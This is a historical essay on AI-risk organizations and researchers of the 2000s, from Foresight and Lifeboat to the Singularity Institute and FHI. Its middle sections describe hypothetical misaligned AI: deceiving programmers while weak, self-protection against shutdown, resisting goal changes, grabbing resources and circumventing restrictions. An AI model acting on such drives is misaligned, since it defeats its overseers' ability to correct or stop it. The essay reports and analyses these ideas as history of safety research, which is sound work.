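Judging by the titles, only one of the eight was directly about AI risk, and its speaker came from the Singularity Institute. Risk was a minority subject unless nearly all of the other nine videos were about it. Some speakers may have mentioned dangers in talks on other subjects, but at least the economists seem to have kept to economics. In SKMurphy's *Foresight 2010 Conference Day Two* (2010), an attendee wrote that neither Hanson nor David Friedman seemed to address what molecular manufacturing combined with AI might lead to.

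By this time Foresight officially listed AI as a danger. *Videos From the Foresight 2010 Conference* (Fight Aging!, 2010) quotes Foresight's description of its mission as promoting the benefits of "nanotechnology, AI, biotech" and similar technologies and helping people avoid the dangers. For most of the decade, Foresight belongs at the third level. It gave other people a place to discuss AI risk, including several who did important work on it, but it had to bring in a speaker from outside when it wanted a talk on Friendly AI.

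### The Lifeboat Foundation

Eric Klien had tried to found a refuge before. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Eric Klien*, he retired in 1991 after building up his salary from a stock analysis software company by investing it in the market. His libertarian views then led him to start the Atlantis Project, a plan for an independent city called Oceania in the Caribbean Sea. The project was defunct by the time Salsbury came across the Lifeboat Foundation, through which Klien now planned a refuge in space.

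In October 2005 Klien invited the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to join the foundation's scientific advisory board. Aaronson published his refusal in *Missing the boat* (2005), which described Lifeboat as a group that wanted a "space ark" in case runaway nanorobots destroyed all life on Earth. He thought this risk was small and argued that nobody can tell whether a precaution against such an unlikely event will help or do harm. For example, the ark might reveal us to hostile aliens whose warships we could destroy only with the gray goo we had outlawed as a precaution. He was more worried about climate change, the loss of forests and fresh water, and nuclear proliferation.

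Neither Aaronson's letter nor his description of the foundation mentions AI, but his readers brought it up. One wrote that computers might someday "inherit the earth", but that it made no sense to plan for this. Another disagreed and recommended Yudkowsky, who had "actually thought carefully about these issues", with links to two works on the Singularity Institute's website. Nobody in the discussion suggested that Lifeboat had done anything about AI. This is only one comment thread, but the post was about Lifeboat, so anyone there who knew of such work would have had a good reason to mention it.

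Klien had more success with other people. The board had 221 members in October 2006, according to an old copy of Wikipedia's *Lifeboat Foundation*. Three had won Nobel Prizes: the physicist Frank Wilczek, the economist Clive Granger and the writer Wole Soyinka. None of the three was known for work on AI, but the foundation also had officers who knew the subject well, so if Lifeboat did little about AI, a lack of understanding was not the reason. Michael Anissimov, its fundraising director, had recently been advocacy director at the Singularity Institute, and Michael Vassar, its director of long-term strategy, later became the Singularity Institute's president.

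An early Lifeboat Foundation brochure, probably from about 2006, gives a better idea of its priorities. The six current programs it lists cover asteroids, biological attacks and pandemics, attacks on the internet, nanotech weapons, surveillance to catch terrorists, and space habitats, but not AI.

One of the 12 programs that the Lifeboat Foundation planned was about AI. It is called "UFAI-Shield", after the Singularity Institute's term "unfriendly AI", and its whole description is "To protect against unfriendly AI (Artificial Intelligence)". The program on particle accelerators has a fuller description, which lists four ways that an experiment might destroy the world. The late 2006 copy of the Wikipedia article also describes programs on AI as still "in the works".

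The foundation now has a program called AIShield, with a long report by members of its advisory board. In *AIShield*, Bach, Berleant and Potapov argue that "the best defense against unfriendly AI is Friendly AI" and support MIRI's proposal for building it. The report uses the name MIRI and refers to Elon Musk's concern about rogue AI, so its present text is later than January 2013 and isn't evidence of what Lifeboat was doing in the 2000s.

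Parts of the report are quite good. Bach and colleagues point out that an AI told to eradicate malaria might do it by eradicating all mammals. They add that even an AI that does exactly what its maker wants could be a disaster. If Plato had built one, it would have created his ideal society and preserved it forever, and we would have none of the social progress made since.

Other parts of the report are hard to reconcile. Near the beginning, it recommends giving AI empathy, so that it can "feel our pain". Later it says that human emotions would be of no use in an AI, and that designers would be very unlikely to include such "pointless and dangerous features". Perhaps empathy can work without emotion, but the report doesn't explain how. It reads like a collection of volunteer contributions, roughly as one would expect from a foundation made up mostly of advisory boards.

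AI had become more prominent at Lifeboat by the end of the period. The *New York Times* profiled the foundation in July 2010 under a headline that mentioned AI alongside asteroids and nanobots, though this shows only that the foundation was talking about AI.

On 6 April 2015, Lifeboat announced its own AI project, "Interactive Friendly AI", citing recent warnings from Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking, Musk and Steve Wozniak (Lifeboat Foundation, 2015). The project was a chatbot that would explain the risks and benefits of AI to the public. The foundation also hoped it would help develop algorithms for future Friendly AI, and asked readers to send in flowcharts of questions and answers that the chatbot should know. According to the announcement, most research on Friendly AI "just produces papers". Lifeboat does not seem to have produced any such papers in the 2000s.

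Lifeboat therefore belongs at the third level throughout the period, and it ranks below Foresight within that level because Foresight's supporters at least discussed the problem in detail. Lifeboat's support for Friendly AI is also poor evidence that organizations other than the Singularity Institute were working on AI risk, since Lifeboat was recommending someone else's research.

### Two smaller groups

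The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded in 2002, worked mostly on nanotechnology. The National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) cites Phoenix and Treder on how the world economy might collapse if assemblers could produce unlimited goods. Hall's choice of lectures in September 2007 also suggests that people associated the center with nanotechnology. On 9 September he spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco about revising Asimov's laws. Three days later, at the center's conference in Tucson, he spoke about what a nanofactory could make.

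The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom co-founded, covered a much wider range of topics. It helped publicize FHI's work on brain emulation in 2008, but there is little sign that it had its own researchers working on AI risk, and Bostrom was doing his work on the subject at Oxford.

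## Researchers who worked on AI dangers outside these institutes

On 24 October 2000, three months after he co-founded the Singularity Institute, Atkins told the Extropians list that some AI researchers were "getting more awake" about Friendly AI. When the discussion turned to who they were, he named only Yudkowsky and two others. One was Ben Goertzel, who was then building an AI at a company called Webmind. The other was Marvin Minsky, who had attended Yudkowsky's talk on Friendly AI at Foresight's gathering that September.

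Yudkowsky replied the same evening that Minsky "hasn't gotten very far". As he remembered it, Minsky had warned that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture, an old problem about prime numbers, might wipe people out to stop them from interfering. Yudkowsky thought this was an elementary case of a subgoal overriding a supergoal, since proving the conjecture should be only a means of helping people. He said of Minsky that he had "written him off unless something new pops up".

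That was probably too harsh. Minsky's example has the same structure as Bostrom's paperclip factory, which came three years later. In *Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2001), Yudkowsky describes clashing with Minsky at the gathering over another version, in which an AI turns the solar system into computing material to solve the Riemann hypothesis. When Yudkowsky started to explain that most definitions of Friendliness would rule this out, Minsky interrupted to say he didn't believe anyone could really define Friendliness. Yudkowsky recalls that Minsky then asked for someone to get Yudkowsky away from the microphone. Minsky was rude, but Yudkowsky's answer depended on a definition that the institute had not yet published.

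Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed about how fast an AI would become more intelligent. Goertzel expected this to happen slowly, within a human economy, while Yudkowsky wanted him at least to design for a very rapid jump. Goertzel may also not have been very worried. Early that October, Atkins had forwarded one of Goertzel's messages to the list. A line that seems to come from it, which another member wrongly credited to Atkins, plays down the danger of an AI turning evil for its own reasons and presents evil people using AI as the greater concern. Years later, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel complained that he had "not yet seen a clear logical argument" for the institute's view of AGI without a provably Friendly design.

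In November 2000 Atkins wrote that it would be good to have "an equivalent of Foresight for the AI area". This is an odd wish from the director of the Singularity Institute, and it suggests that he saw the institute mainly as an AI-building project that would deal with safety "as we go". Max More of the Extropy Institute replied the same day in *AI safeguards* (2000) that he was already planning a discussion called "Machine intelligence: Threat or opportunity?" for a retreat in early 2001.

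Few people expected much help from mainstream AI researchers. In the thread where Atkins had named Goertzel and Minsky, Damien Broderick guessed that mainstream researchers would find the subject premature. He compared working on it to making sure a horse-drawn buggy's windshield could survive breaking the sound barrier.

### Bill Hibbard's proposal

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center, published his own proposal for safe AI in the same year as *Creating Friendly AI*. His *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) appeared in a column that normally covered computer visualization. He expected intelligent machines within about 100 years and thought that fixed rules like Asimov's could not control them, because rules are ambiguous. Like Hall, he worried that a machine would look for loopholes like a very clever lawyer.

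Hibbard instead wanted to give machines emotions, meaning the values that reward or discourage behavior as a machine learns. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then permanently build what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones, which would learn to predict human happiness and act to increase it. Hibbard called this unconditional love for all humans.

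Hibbard saw that a machine carelessly designed to maximize human happiness could be deadly. Suppose nine people have a happiness of 8 and a tenth has a happiness of 2. The average is 7.4, and a machine that maximizes the average can raise it to 8 by letting the unhappy person die. Hibbard wanted machines to value each person as a mother values each of her children, and to give the most attention where it is needed. He also thought machines should have no values that serve their own interests, because people would not understand the machines' thoughts well enough to notice when those interests conflicted with human ones.

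Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than we do and would not be fooled by tiny pictures. In *Magical Categories*, posted by the end of August 2008, Yudkowsky replied that the AI could tell the two apart and still count both as smiles.

His argument is about how machines learn from examples. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. Every way of sorting those images into smiles and everything else is a different concept. Each labeled picture eliminates half of the remaining concepts, but any realistic number of pictures leaves an enormous number of concepts that fit them all. Some of these concepts include molecular smiley faces and some don't. If the AI never saw a molecular smiley face in training,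 the examples can't determine which concept it will learn.

Yudkowsky added that even a perfect concept of a smile would not be enough. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it would seem to work. Once it was powerful, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. One reader thought an AI that understood its situation would please its programmers mainly to trick them, a danger *Creating Friendly AI* had already raised.

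Hibbard eventually gave up the proposal, but he did not concede the point about smiley faces. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that the real error was that the AI would change people to make them easier to satisfy, and that this made the argument about smiley faces "moot". But the error he described is very close to Yudkowsky's point about wiring people's faces.

### Hibbard on politics

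Hibbard's criticism of the institute has held up better than his design. He thought a ban on intelligent machines was hopeless because people would want the wealth the machines could bring. But he thought people would accept regulation, as they do for cars and household chemicals. *Creating Friendly AI* had dismissed the idea of regulation. Yudkowsky expected any rules from Congress to be "completely unworkable", and he argued that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle safety well.

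In his 2003 critique of the institute's guidelines, Hibbard argued that the owners of the most powerful AIs, not the researchers, would choose the goals. These AIs would run on computers that cost $5 billion, not $5,000. A company would choose profit, and a government would choose political and military power. Because the guidelines didn't define words such as "valid" and "good", a rich owner could interpret them however it liked. Hibbard wanted a public movement strong enough to create an agency that would monitor AI development and enforce rules. The institute asked him for a draft regulation, and he wrote one.

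Hibbard repeated the argument in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), about Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal. He found it hard to imagine the Singularity Institute beating Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense to true AI. If it did, he expected the government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison. He cited George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist who, by Hibbard's account, received similar treatment after applying for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. If Hibbard was right, the institute's plan to reach superintelligence first would fail even with a perfect design.

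This work seems to have been one man's research under a project title, without strong backing from any organization. Hibbard presents *The SSEC Machine Intelligence Project*, named for the Space Science and Engineering Center, on his website, but he calls the method "my approach" and gives himself as the contact. His later book (2014) lists his affiliations as the University of Wisconsin and MIRI, the institute he had criticized.

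### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" is probably the most influential paper on AI risk from the 2000s that came from outside the Singularity Institute and FHI. It appeared in February 2008 in the first AGI conference's proceedings, which Goertzel co-edited. According to its online abstract, the paper shows why AI systems with harmless goals will not necessarily be harmless (Omohundro 2007).

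In a ten-minute talk in Memphis that March, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro made the argument using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot could use neural networks or any other method, as long as it chose the actions most likely to achieve its goal. If it became able to change its own software, it would have a strong reason to improve itself, because a better algorithm would improve every game it played from then on. But a change that accidentally altered its goal could ruin all those games, so it would also have a reason to study itself carefully and make its goal explicit before changing anything.

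Omohundro next considers consistency. A person might prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If they will pay $100 for each move to a city they prefer, three moves bring them back to where they started, $300 poorer. Omohundro uses a theorem from economics to argue that an agent can avoid such losses only if it acts as though it maximizes expected utility. This means giving every outcome a number and choosing the action with the highest average, weighted by probability. Competitors force people and animals to correct only the inconsistencies that somebody is already exploiting. An AI that can examine its own code could look for the others before anyone exploits them.

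Three more drives follow:

- *The robot protects its utility function.* Like the AI that painted cars green, it resists changes to its goal.
- *It protects itself.* A robot that someone has switched off plays no chess at all.
- *It acquires resources.* More space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and nothing in the goal of playing chess gives the robot a reason to care whom it hurts to get them.

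Omohundro found three exceptions to the first of these. A robot might have an odd goal that refers to its own stored goal. It might delete part of a very large utility function to save memory. It might also add a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would harm it, and reveal this to its rivals to deter them from attacking. He credits this last suggestion to Carl Shulman.

He doubted that simple restrictions would work. If programmers blocked the robot's access to its own code, or made it feel something like nausea at the thought of changing that code, the robot would treat the restriction as another problem to solve. It might build a second program to do what it could not.

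Omohundro's argument allows for exceptions, because he defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". It also assumes that the AI has a goal that reaches into the future. If a chess program's only goal is to find the best move in the current position, unplugging it after the game doesn't interfere with that goal. How many advanced AIs will have long-range goals is a separate question, and Drexler later argued, as part of his case for AI services, that they don't need them.

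Other critics disliked the idea of basic AI drives altogether. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) summarizes it as a claim that, for AI systems with such drives, the goal always justifies the means. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalls audience members standing up "red in the face" to object. He had expected them to agree that there was a problem and start designing safe systems.

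Omohundro did have an organization, Self-Aware Systems. Its web page *Positive Intelligent Technologies*, from about 2015, calls it "a Palo Alto think tank" that works to make intelligent technologies benefit humanity. But another page, probably from around 2010, says it was developing "a new kind of software" that would act on the meaning of information. So at the end of the 2000s it seems to have been at least partly a software developer whose president also wrote about AI risk.

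### Machine ethics

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that take right and wrong into account. Mitchell Waldrop proposed the name in *AI Magazine* in 1987, according to Timelines Wiki, and argued that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers intended it. The field took shape at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in fall 2005. Two of the organizers, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, worked on programs that could advise on dilemmas in medical care. In October 2008 Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published *Moral Machines*, billed as the first book on the challenge of building artificial moral agents.

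These researchers and the Singularity Institute both wanted to know how a machine could have good values. The field also had some exposure to the subject of superintelligence, since Hibbard submitted a paper called *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* to the 2005 symposium. But someone who builds a medical adviser mostly needs to know what good advice is and how to express it in a program. If the program gets a case wrong, people can fix it, whereas the designers of a Friendly AI could not count on being able to correct its mistakes.

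Two talks at the Memphis conference illustrate the difference. Ron Arkin spoke before Omohundro about the ethics of military robots, and ended by suggesting that some of the audience might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro began by saying that chess machines could be dangerous too. Arkin was discussing robots that were dangerous because of the job people gave them, while Omohundro thought a sufficiently powerful AI could be dangerous in any job.

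Machine ethics as a whole should therefore not count as AI risk work, though some people in the field did both. The Singularity Institute had some reason to set it aside in its 2011 appeal. Machine ethics was also a field with symposia and books, not an organization.

### The AAAI panel

AAAI was the largest organization to consider AI risk in the 2000s. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Wallach and Allen, 2009) lists the panel's 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden. None of the members were from the Singularity Institute or FHI.

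According to AAAI, part of the panel's assignment from the start was to respond to concerns that people might lose control of "computer-based intelligences". Its reading included Good on the intelligence explosion and Vinge on the Singularity. David McAllester led the one of its three groups that took up these questions. Of the other two, one dealt with disruptive advances and the other with ethical and legal problems.

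After several months of email and phone calls, panel members met at Asilomar, California, on 21 and 22 February 2009. Molecular biologists had held a famous meeting there in 1975 to discuss the risks of combining DNA from different organisms. They had paused their research because it was moving so fast. In their interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) say that AI scientists, by contrast, openly called their own field's progress "somewhat disappointing".

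The panel was skeptical about an intelligence explosion and about "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The group on control suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and returning attention to shorter-term problems, some of them serious, such as malware that could learn about its victims and secretly act against them. But members agreed that research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems would be useful. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was.

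Yudkowsky's charge of a "snap judgment" seems unfair to a panel that had discussed the subject for months, but he had a better case against its published reasoning. The interim report gives the panel's conclusion about an intelligence explosion without an argument for it, and slow progress in the past is weak evidence about a process that might speed itself up. A final report might have explained more, but none had come out by August 2009, and when an academic publisher reprinted the panel's report in 2012, it used the interim version.

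The members' confidence didn't last long. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides from about five years later, Selman recalls that the warnings had come from outside AI and seemed "too alarmist". Since then, he says, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear.

The panel was temporary. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the long-running study of that name to the panel's work, but that study began well after the 2000s. AAAI had a permanent staff but many other concerns, so, like Oxford University, it was not a dedicated AI risk organization.

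### Work without a lasting organization

Self-Aware Systems comes closest to being a second dedicated AI risk organization outside Oxford. It was small, but the Singularity Institute was tiny too in November 2000, when its director, Atkins, told the Extropians that he was "not even involved in the day to day work". The purpose of Self-Aware Systems matters more than its size. If Omohundro's group existed mainly to make AI safe before 2010, the Singularity Institute was not alone by about 2007. The description of the group as a software developer counts against this, although the Singularity Institute had also been trying to develop software while it worked on safety.

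The individuals are stronger evidence that the Singularity Institute was not alone in this work. Minsky had the core of the paperclip argument by 2000, Hibbard published a detailed proposal in 2001, and Omohundro explained why a wide range of goals could lead to the same dangerous behavior. Most of them knew the Singularity Institute and argued with its staff, so they were not entirely independent of it, but the legal scholar Richard Posner probably was. His 2004 book *Catastrophe* discusses the risks of AGI at some length, and Timelines Wiki quotes a MIRI blog post that calls his analysis apparently independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Unlike them, Posner worried mainly that machines would become self-aware and refuse to take orders from a "dumber species".

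None of these people created an institution that hired others to continue the work during the decade. Minsky, by Yudkowsky's account, had no interest in discussing his example with anyone, and Hibbard's project seems to have depended entirely on Hibbard. These cases are therefore fairly consistent with the claim that the Singularity Institute was the only AI risk organization, though Self-Aware Systems leaves some doubt. They do show that people outside the Institute also took the danger seriously.

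## How the Singularity Institute and FHI divided the work

Unlike Hibbard, who worked mostly alone, the Singularity Institute and FHI could pay several people to keep thinking about the future of AI. Kaj Sotala compared their results in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* because he wanted to know which of them would do more with his donations. He counted only concrete output and ignored new staff and successful fundraising. For FHI, he could summarize its own report on its achievements for the period. The Singularity Institute had no such report, so he compiled its record mostly from its blog and publications page. He took citation counts from Google Scholar without removing self-citations.

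| Output, 2008–2010 | FHI | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22 highlighted journal articles | 15 papers |
| Citations to those papers | 59 | 1 |
| Book chapters | 34 | Not counted |
| Talks | 95 | Not counted |
| Media appearances | About 100 | Not counted |
| Events | 3 | Singularity Summits every year, and two AGI conferences that Goertzel organized |
| Other | Policy advice to 23 groups or events | About a million words of online essays, 27 visiting fellows |

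Sotala said he didn't have the energy to search the blog for the institute's talks and media appearances, but at a glance it had far fewer of both than FHI. FHI's media list included BBC television and a radio station in Kenya. Bostrom and Sandberg had advised the UK Home Office, an office of Singapore's prime minister and a Stockholm insurance company.

The two budgets were roughly the same size. The Singularity Institute took in $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009. A commenter, David Althaus, put FHI's funding at about $711,000 for the year to September 2009. He doubled the total donations listed in FHI's annual report because, according to the report, donors supplied about half the budget. Both institutes had small staffs. The Singularity Institute paid three salaries in each of those years, and FHI's research staff consisted of Bostrom and Sandberg for half the period.

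Sotala found FHI's accomplishments "a lot more impressive overall", but added that FHI was less tightly focused on AI. That matters a lot to the question of who worked on AI risk.

### Counting only the work on AI

Of the 59 citations to FHI's articles, 39 were to one paper on cognitive enhancement. Bostrom had posted a draft of it in 2006, so there had been more time to cite it than the others. The second most cited, with five, was "Probing the Improbable", which is about estimates of very small risks. If scientists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment will cause a disaster, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument contains a mistake, the possible mistake matters far more than the number they calculated. This point is useful to anyone who studies AI risk, but the paper isn't about AI. The other 20 articles had 15 citations in total. Sotala also added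 the brain emulation roadmap, which had another 15.

Two of FHI's three highlighted books were the hardcover and paperback of *Human Enhancement*, and the third was a paperback of a book Bostrom had published in 2002. Two of its three events were about cognitive enhancement, and the third was about governance in a turbulent world. FHI's publications list has 50 entries for these years, and going by the titles, only Armstrong's *Utility Indifference* concerns the dangers of AI. It was a technical report, so it would not have been among the 22 journal articles.

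The Singularity Institute's papers were mostly about AI. *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong reader's study of the institute's finances, lists ten papers and talks from 2009. Eight have AI, machine ethics or an intelligence explosion in the title. In one of them, Carl Shulman wrote about arms control. A paper by Peter de Blanc, a visiting fellow, considers an AI that takes every computable hypothesis about its surroundings seriously. He showed that, under certain assumptions, such an AI cannot assign an expected value to any plan if there is no upper limit to how much it can value an outcome.

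If the rest of its 15 papers were similar, the Singularity Institute produced about a dozen papers on AI in three years, while FHI produced one. FHI had more citations overall, 59 to one, but probably none of FHI's were to work on AI risk. The Singularity Institute's one citation was to its paper "Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence". These counts mostly suggest that very few academics were reading either institute's work on AI risk.

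The same standard excludes much of the Singularity Institute's other output. Yudkowsky's million words were mainly about rationality, and some date from before 2008. The Summits covered emerging technologies generally. One commenter objected that the visiting fellows were an input, and that the institute could list them even "if all the people there twiddled their thumbs all day".

Citations are also a poor measure of recent papers and blog posts. A paper from 2010 had been out for less than two years, and scholars rarely cite blog posts, however many people read them. One commenter suspected that people in the discussion favored citations because they are "easier to count than converts". Influence on people is also hard to credit to one institute. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for the Singularity Institute and soon became its executive director, credited the Summit with bringing in the philosopher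 David Chalmers, who went on to make academic contributions. But FHI's achievement report lists Chalmers among its own visitors.

The largest omission is probably Bostrom's book. He had been working on it since 2009, but it isn't in FHI's count because it didn't come out until 2014. It reached far more people than any of the papers Sotala counted.

### Credibility and independence

In *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, Muehlhauser called the two institutes "quite nicely complementary" and thought that ranking them missed the point. Oxford's name brought credibility and funding to the study of existential risk, and FHI used both to produce peer-reviewed papers, books from Oxford University Press, conferences and press coverage. The Singularity Institute was "less constrained by conservatism or the university system", which left it free to do foundational work on Friendly AI and to try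 odd projects, such as fan fiction, that drew new people to the subject.

*Creating Friendly AI* is a good example of what independence allowed. It described a machine that nobody knew how to build, and Yudkowsky, who had no university degree, wrote it in a vocabulary he had largely invented. It is hard to imagine an academic journal publishing it in 2001, or an Oxford appointment panel hiring him to write it. Independence also had a disadvantage, since the Home Office was unlikely to ask the Singularity Institute for advice.

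Joshua Fox described the same arrangement as more of a trade-off. FHI could draw on the resources of an established university but had to follow "a more conservative path". The Singularity Institute had less money and prestige but could take radical new directions. Fox was "not quite sure" that this made them complementary. He was right to doubt it, because two groups can be good at different things without either making the other's work more useful.

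Bostrom's book is again the best evidence that the two organizations' work fit together. A commenter in an earlier LessWrong discussion described the manuscript as a fairly comprehensive summary of the work of people around the Singularity Institute. That seems unfair to Bostrom, who had been writing about superintelligence since 1997, but Sandberg similarly described "The Superintelligent Will" as formalizing existing discussions. People had worked out some of the ideas on mailing lists and blogs, and Bostrom then put them into a form that other academics could read and criticize. This is roughly the division of labor that Muehlhauser had in mind.

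It depended on Bostrom having time to do it, however, and much of FHI's time went to other subjects.

### Bostrom's explanation

In that earlier discussion, another reader complained that Bostrom and Sandberg seemed to be the only people at FHI doing research related to AI risk, apart from Robin Hanson, if he counted as working there. On this view, well under half of any extra donation would pay for AI work.

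The complaint leaves out Armstrong, whose report on indifference had come out in 2010. It also makes the situation sound worse than it was, since FHI had no other researchers for much of the preceding period. But it gives Bostrom and Sandberg too much credit, because they published mostly on other subjects.

Bostrom answered the complaint himself, and Sotala copied the answer into his thread. Bostrom attributed much of the scatter in FHI's topics to a lack of unrestricted money and of any guarantee of future funding. Without enough private donors, he wrote, "we have to chase academic funding pots", and those grants required work on less important problems. He said that with unrestricted funds he would probably choose much the same research as somebody who shared the Singularity Institute's view of the future. He thought it would be unfortunate if donors treated the less relevant work as a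 reason not to give.

Bostrom was asking for money, so he had a motive to give this explanation. But Sandberg quotes the same comment in his history of FHI, which he wrote when the institute no longer had donors to persuade. He agrees that its members sometimes had to research less relevant topics "just to pay the bills" and to fit in with the academics around them.

Money does not fully explain the division of work, because FHI's topics were broad from the start. FHI had not yet filled its first vacancies when it published its founding announcement, which described four research programs. Two of them were about improving human abilities and the ethics and public perception of doing so. AI was named only once, together with molecular manufacturing, in a question about how radical technologies would influence the human future. Bostrom may have chosen the topics partly to suit Oxford, but he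 was also interested in enhancement for its own sake. In April 2006 he described FHI's agenda as "opportunistic", meaning that it would pursue whatever questions were open to analysis and promised the greatest benefit.

FHI was also expected to use its founding money to study a broad range of issues. According to Sandberg, its role within the James Martin School was to look out for "long-term, overarching issues", while the school's other institutes covered more specific topics. An institute devoted only to AI might not have suited that role.

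According to the annual report that Althaus used, about half of FHI's money in the year to September 2009 came from the James Martin School and about half from a few philanthropists. Little of that year's money, then, could have come from the academic grants Bostrom complained about. Both accounts could be true if FHI was still publishing work from earlier grants, such as the European enhancement project, or needed a respectable record to win later ones. Some of the gifts may also have come with conditions. But the need to satisfy grant-makers was probably not the only reason FHI published so little on AI in 2009.

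Hiring was also difficult. FHI chose Eric Mandelbaum from more than 170 applicants for a research fellowship. By Althaus's account, he was mainly interested in the philosophy of mind and had written on John Locke's answer to an old puzzle about perception. He later left for an ordinary philosophy job. Bostrom said that with each appointment he had to choose between a weaker researcher who already worked on the right problems and a slightly stronger one who might do irrelevant work. More money would have let him hire more people, but it would not have created more good candidates who wanted to study AI risk.

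Private donations gave the Singularity Institute the freedom that Bostrom wanted, since it didn't have to win academic grants. According to *SIAI*, three donors gave it a total of $323,000 in 2007, including $125,000 from Peter Thiel. Its papers were nearly all about AI, but the same money also supported Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, and the institute later considered a panel on nutrition.

### Which institute to fund

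For donors, the question was how much good one more dollar would do. A commenter called steven0461 showed why an institute's past output is a poor guide to this. In the commenter's example, two organizations each have $500,000 and achieve the same amount, but one has to spend $250,000 on fundraising. It therefore achieves as much with the remaining $250,000 as the other does with $500,000. If extra money is as productive as the money each organization already spends on its work, a new donation to the one that fundraises will do twice as much good as a donation to the other.

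Shulman estimated that a postdoctoral researcher at FHI cost about $200,000 for two years, including office space, travel and benefits. He guessed that FHI got the equivalent of one Sandberg or Toby Ord from every two or three hires. On these figures, two years of work from such a person would have cost a donor $400,000 to $600,000, and the work might not have been about AI. Shulman said that Oxford also took a share of many grants and charged FHI for the use of facilities, perhaps including high rent.

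A donor could reduce this uncertainty by funding a position specifically on machine intelligence, which FHI could create, and then judging the results by what one person produced. This suggests that the spread of topics was less of an obstacle for large donors than for people giving a few hundred dollars. Small donors in the United States also faced the nuisance of having to give through a separate organization, and one commenter gave up on donating to FHI after learning this.

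The Singularity Institute was cheaper but had trouble demonstrating its quality. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Holden Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. After speaking to its staff in February 2011, Karnofsky (2011) explained that he accepted many of their premises but saw few achievements that would be hard for others to match. He also thought the people best placed to judge their arguments mostly ignored them. The institute's publications were in philosophy, which he considered of doubtful relevance.

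The staff accepted that this was a fair view for an outsider. They also told him that they had no immediate plans for more money, but by August they had some. In its *Strategic Plan* (2011), the Singularity Institute said it would use another $500,000 a year to hire two researchers, run a summer program for gifted young mathematicians and programmers, offer prizes for solving important problems, and hold workshops.

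Karnofsky doubted that the institute had the right people, and a comparison with FHI couldn't settle that question. But his criticism supports part of Muehlhauser's argument. As an outsider who couldn't judge the research himself, Karnofsky looked for signs that experts respected it. FHI had many more of those signs, but it had earned most of them for work on other subjects.

Another commenter, shokwave, suggested a more drastic solution but called it "fanciful". The Singularity Institute already wanted another organization to take over its rationality training, so shokwave suggested that perhaps it should hand its existential risk work to FHI as well. A rationality college would send promising researchers to a joint project on existential risk, and mathematicians to the Singularity Institute to work on Friendly AI theory.

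This division would have given each institute a clearer job. But Friendly AI theory was all, or the largest part, of the Singularity Institute's existential risk work, so it isn't obvious what would have moved to Oxford. The most likely candidates are general papers on the strategy and risks of AI, such as Shulman's on arms control, but the Oxford institute had hardly anyone to work on them at the time.

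### Whether anyone planned it

The *Strategic Plan*, where an agreed division of labor would naturally appear, doesn't assign FHI any part of the problem. It mentions FHI once, as one of the "sympathetic organizations" that might help with the workshops if the extra $500,000 arrived.

The plan also says that the Singularity Institute "is currently the only organization dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from artificial ...", a plainer claim to be alone than anything its staff had written in 2010. The same document names FHI, so the claim does not come from overlooking it. The claim is compatible with FHI's record because FHI also studied enhancement and pandemics, and so was not "dedicated" to AI risk. But a reader who missed that word would wrongly conclude that no other organization worked on the problem. The plan is not entirely consistent on this point either, since its section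 on history calls the institute "a leading organization" of this kind.

Sandberg doesn't mention any decision by FHI to leave the technical work on Friendly AI to Yudkowsky. He attributes how little FHI published on AI to money and academic pressure. Such a decision would have fit FHI's approach, though. Sandberg writes that its members tried to concentrate on whatever they could add most to, and recognized that others might be better placed to work on many worthy topics. The two staffs also knew each other well enough to discuss dividing the work.

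The founders' choices explain most of the difference. Bostrom was a professional philosopher who wanted a university institute, and he accepted the grants, appointment panels and respectable topics that came with it. Yudkowsky wanted to build an AI, which no philosophy faculty would have paid for, and he found private donors who would. Each institute then did the work that its people and funders allowed. Muehlhauser described the resulting division of work accurately in 2011, but the institutes had not planned it.

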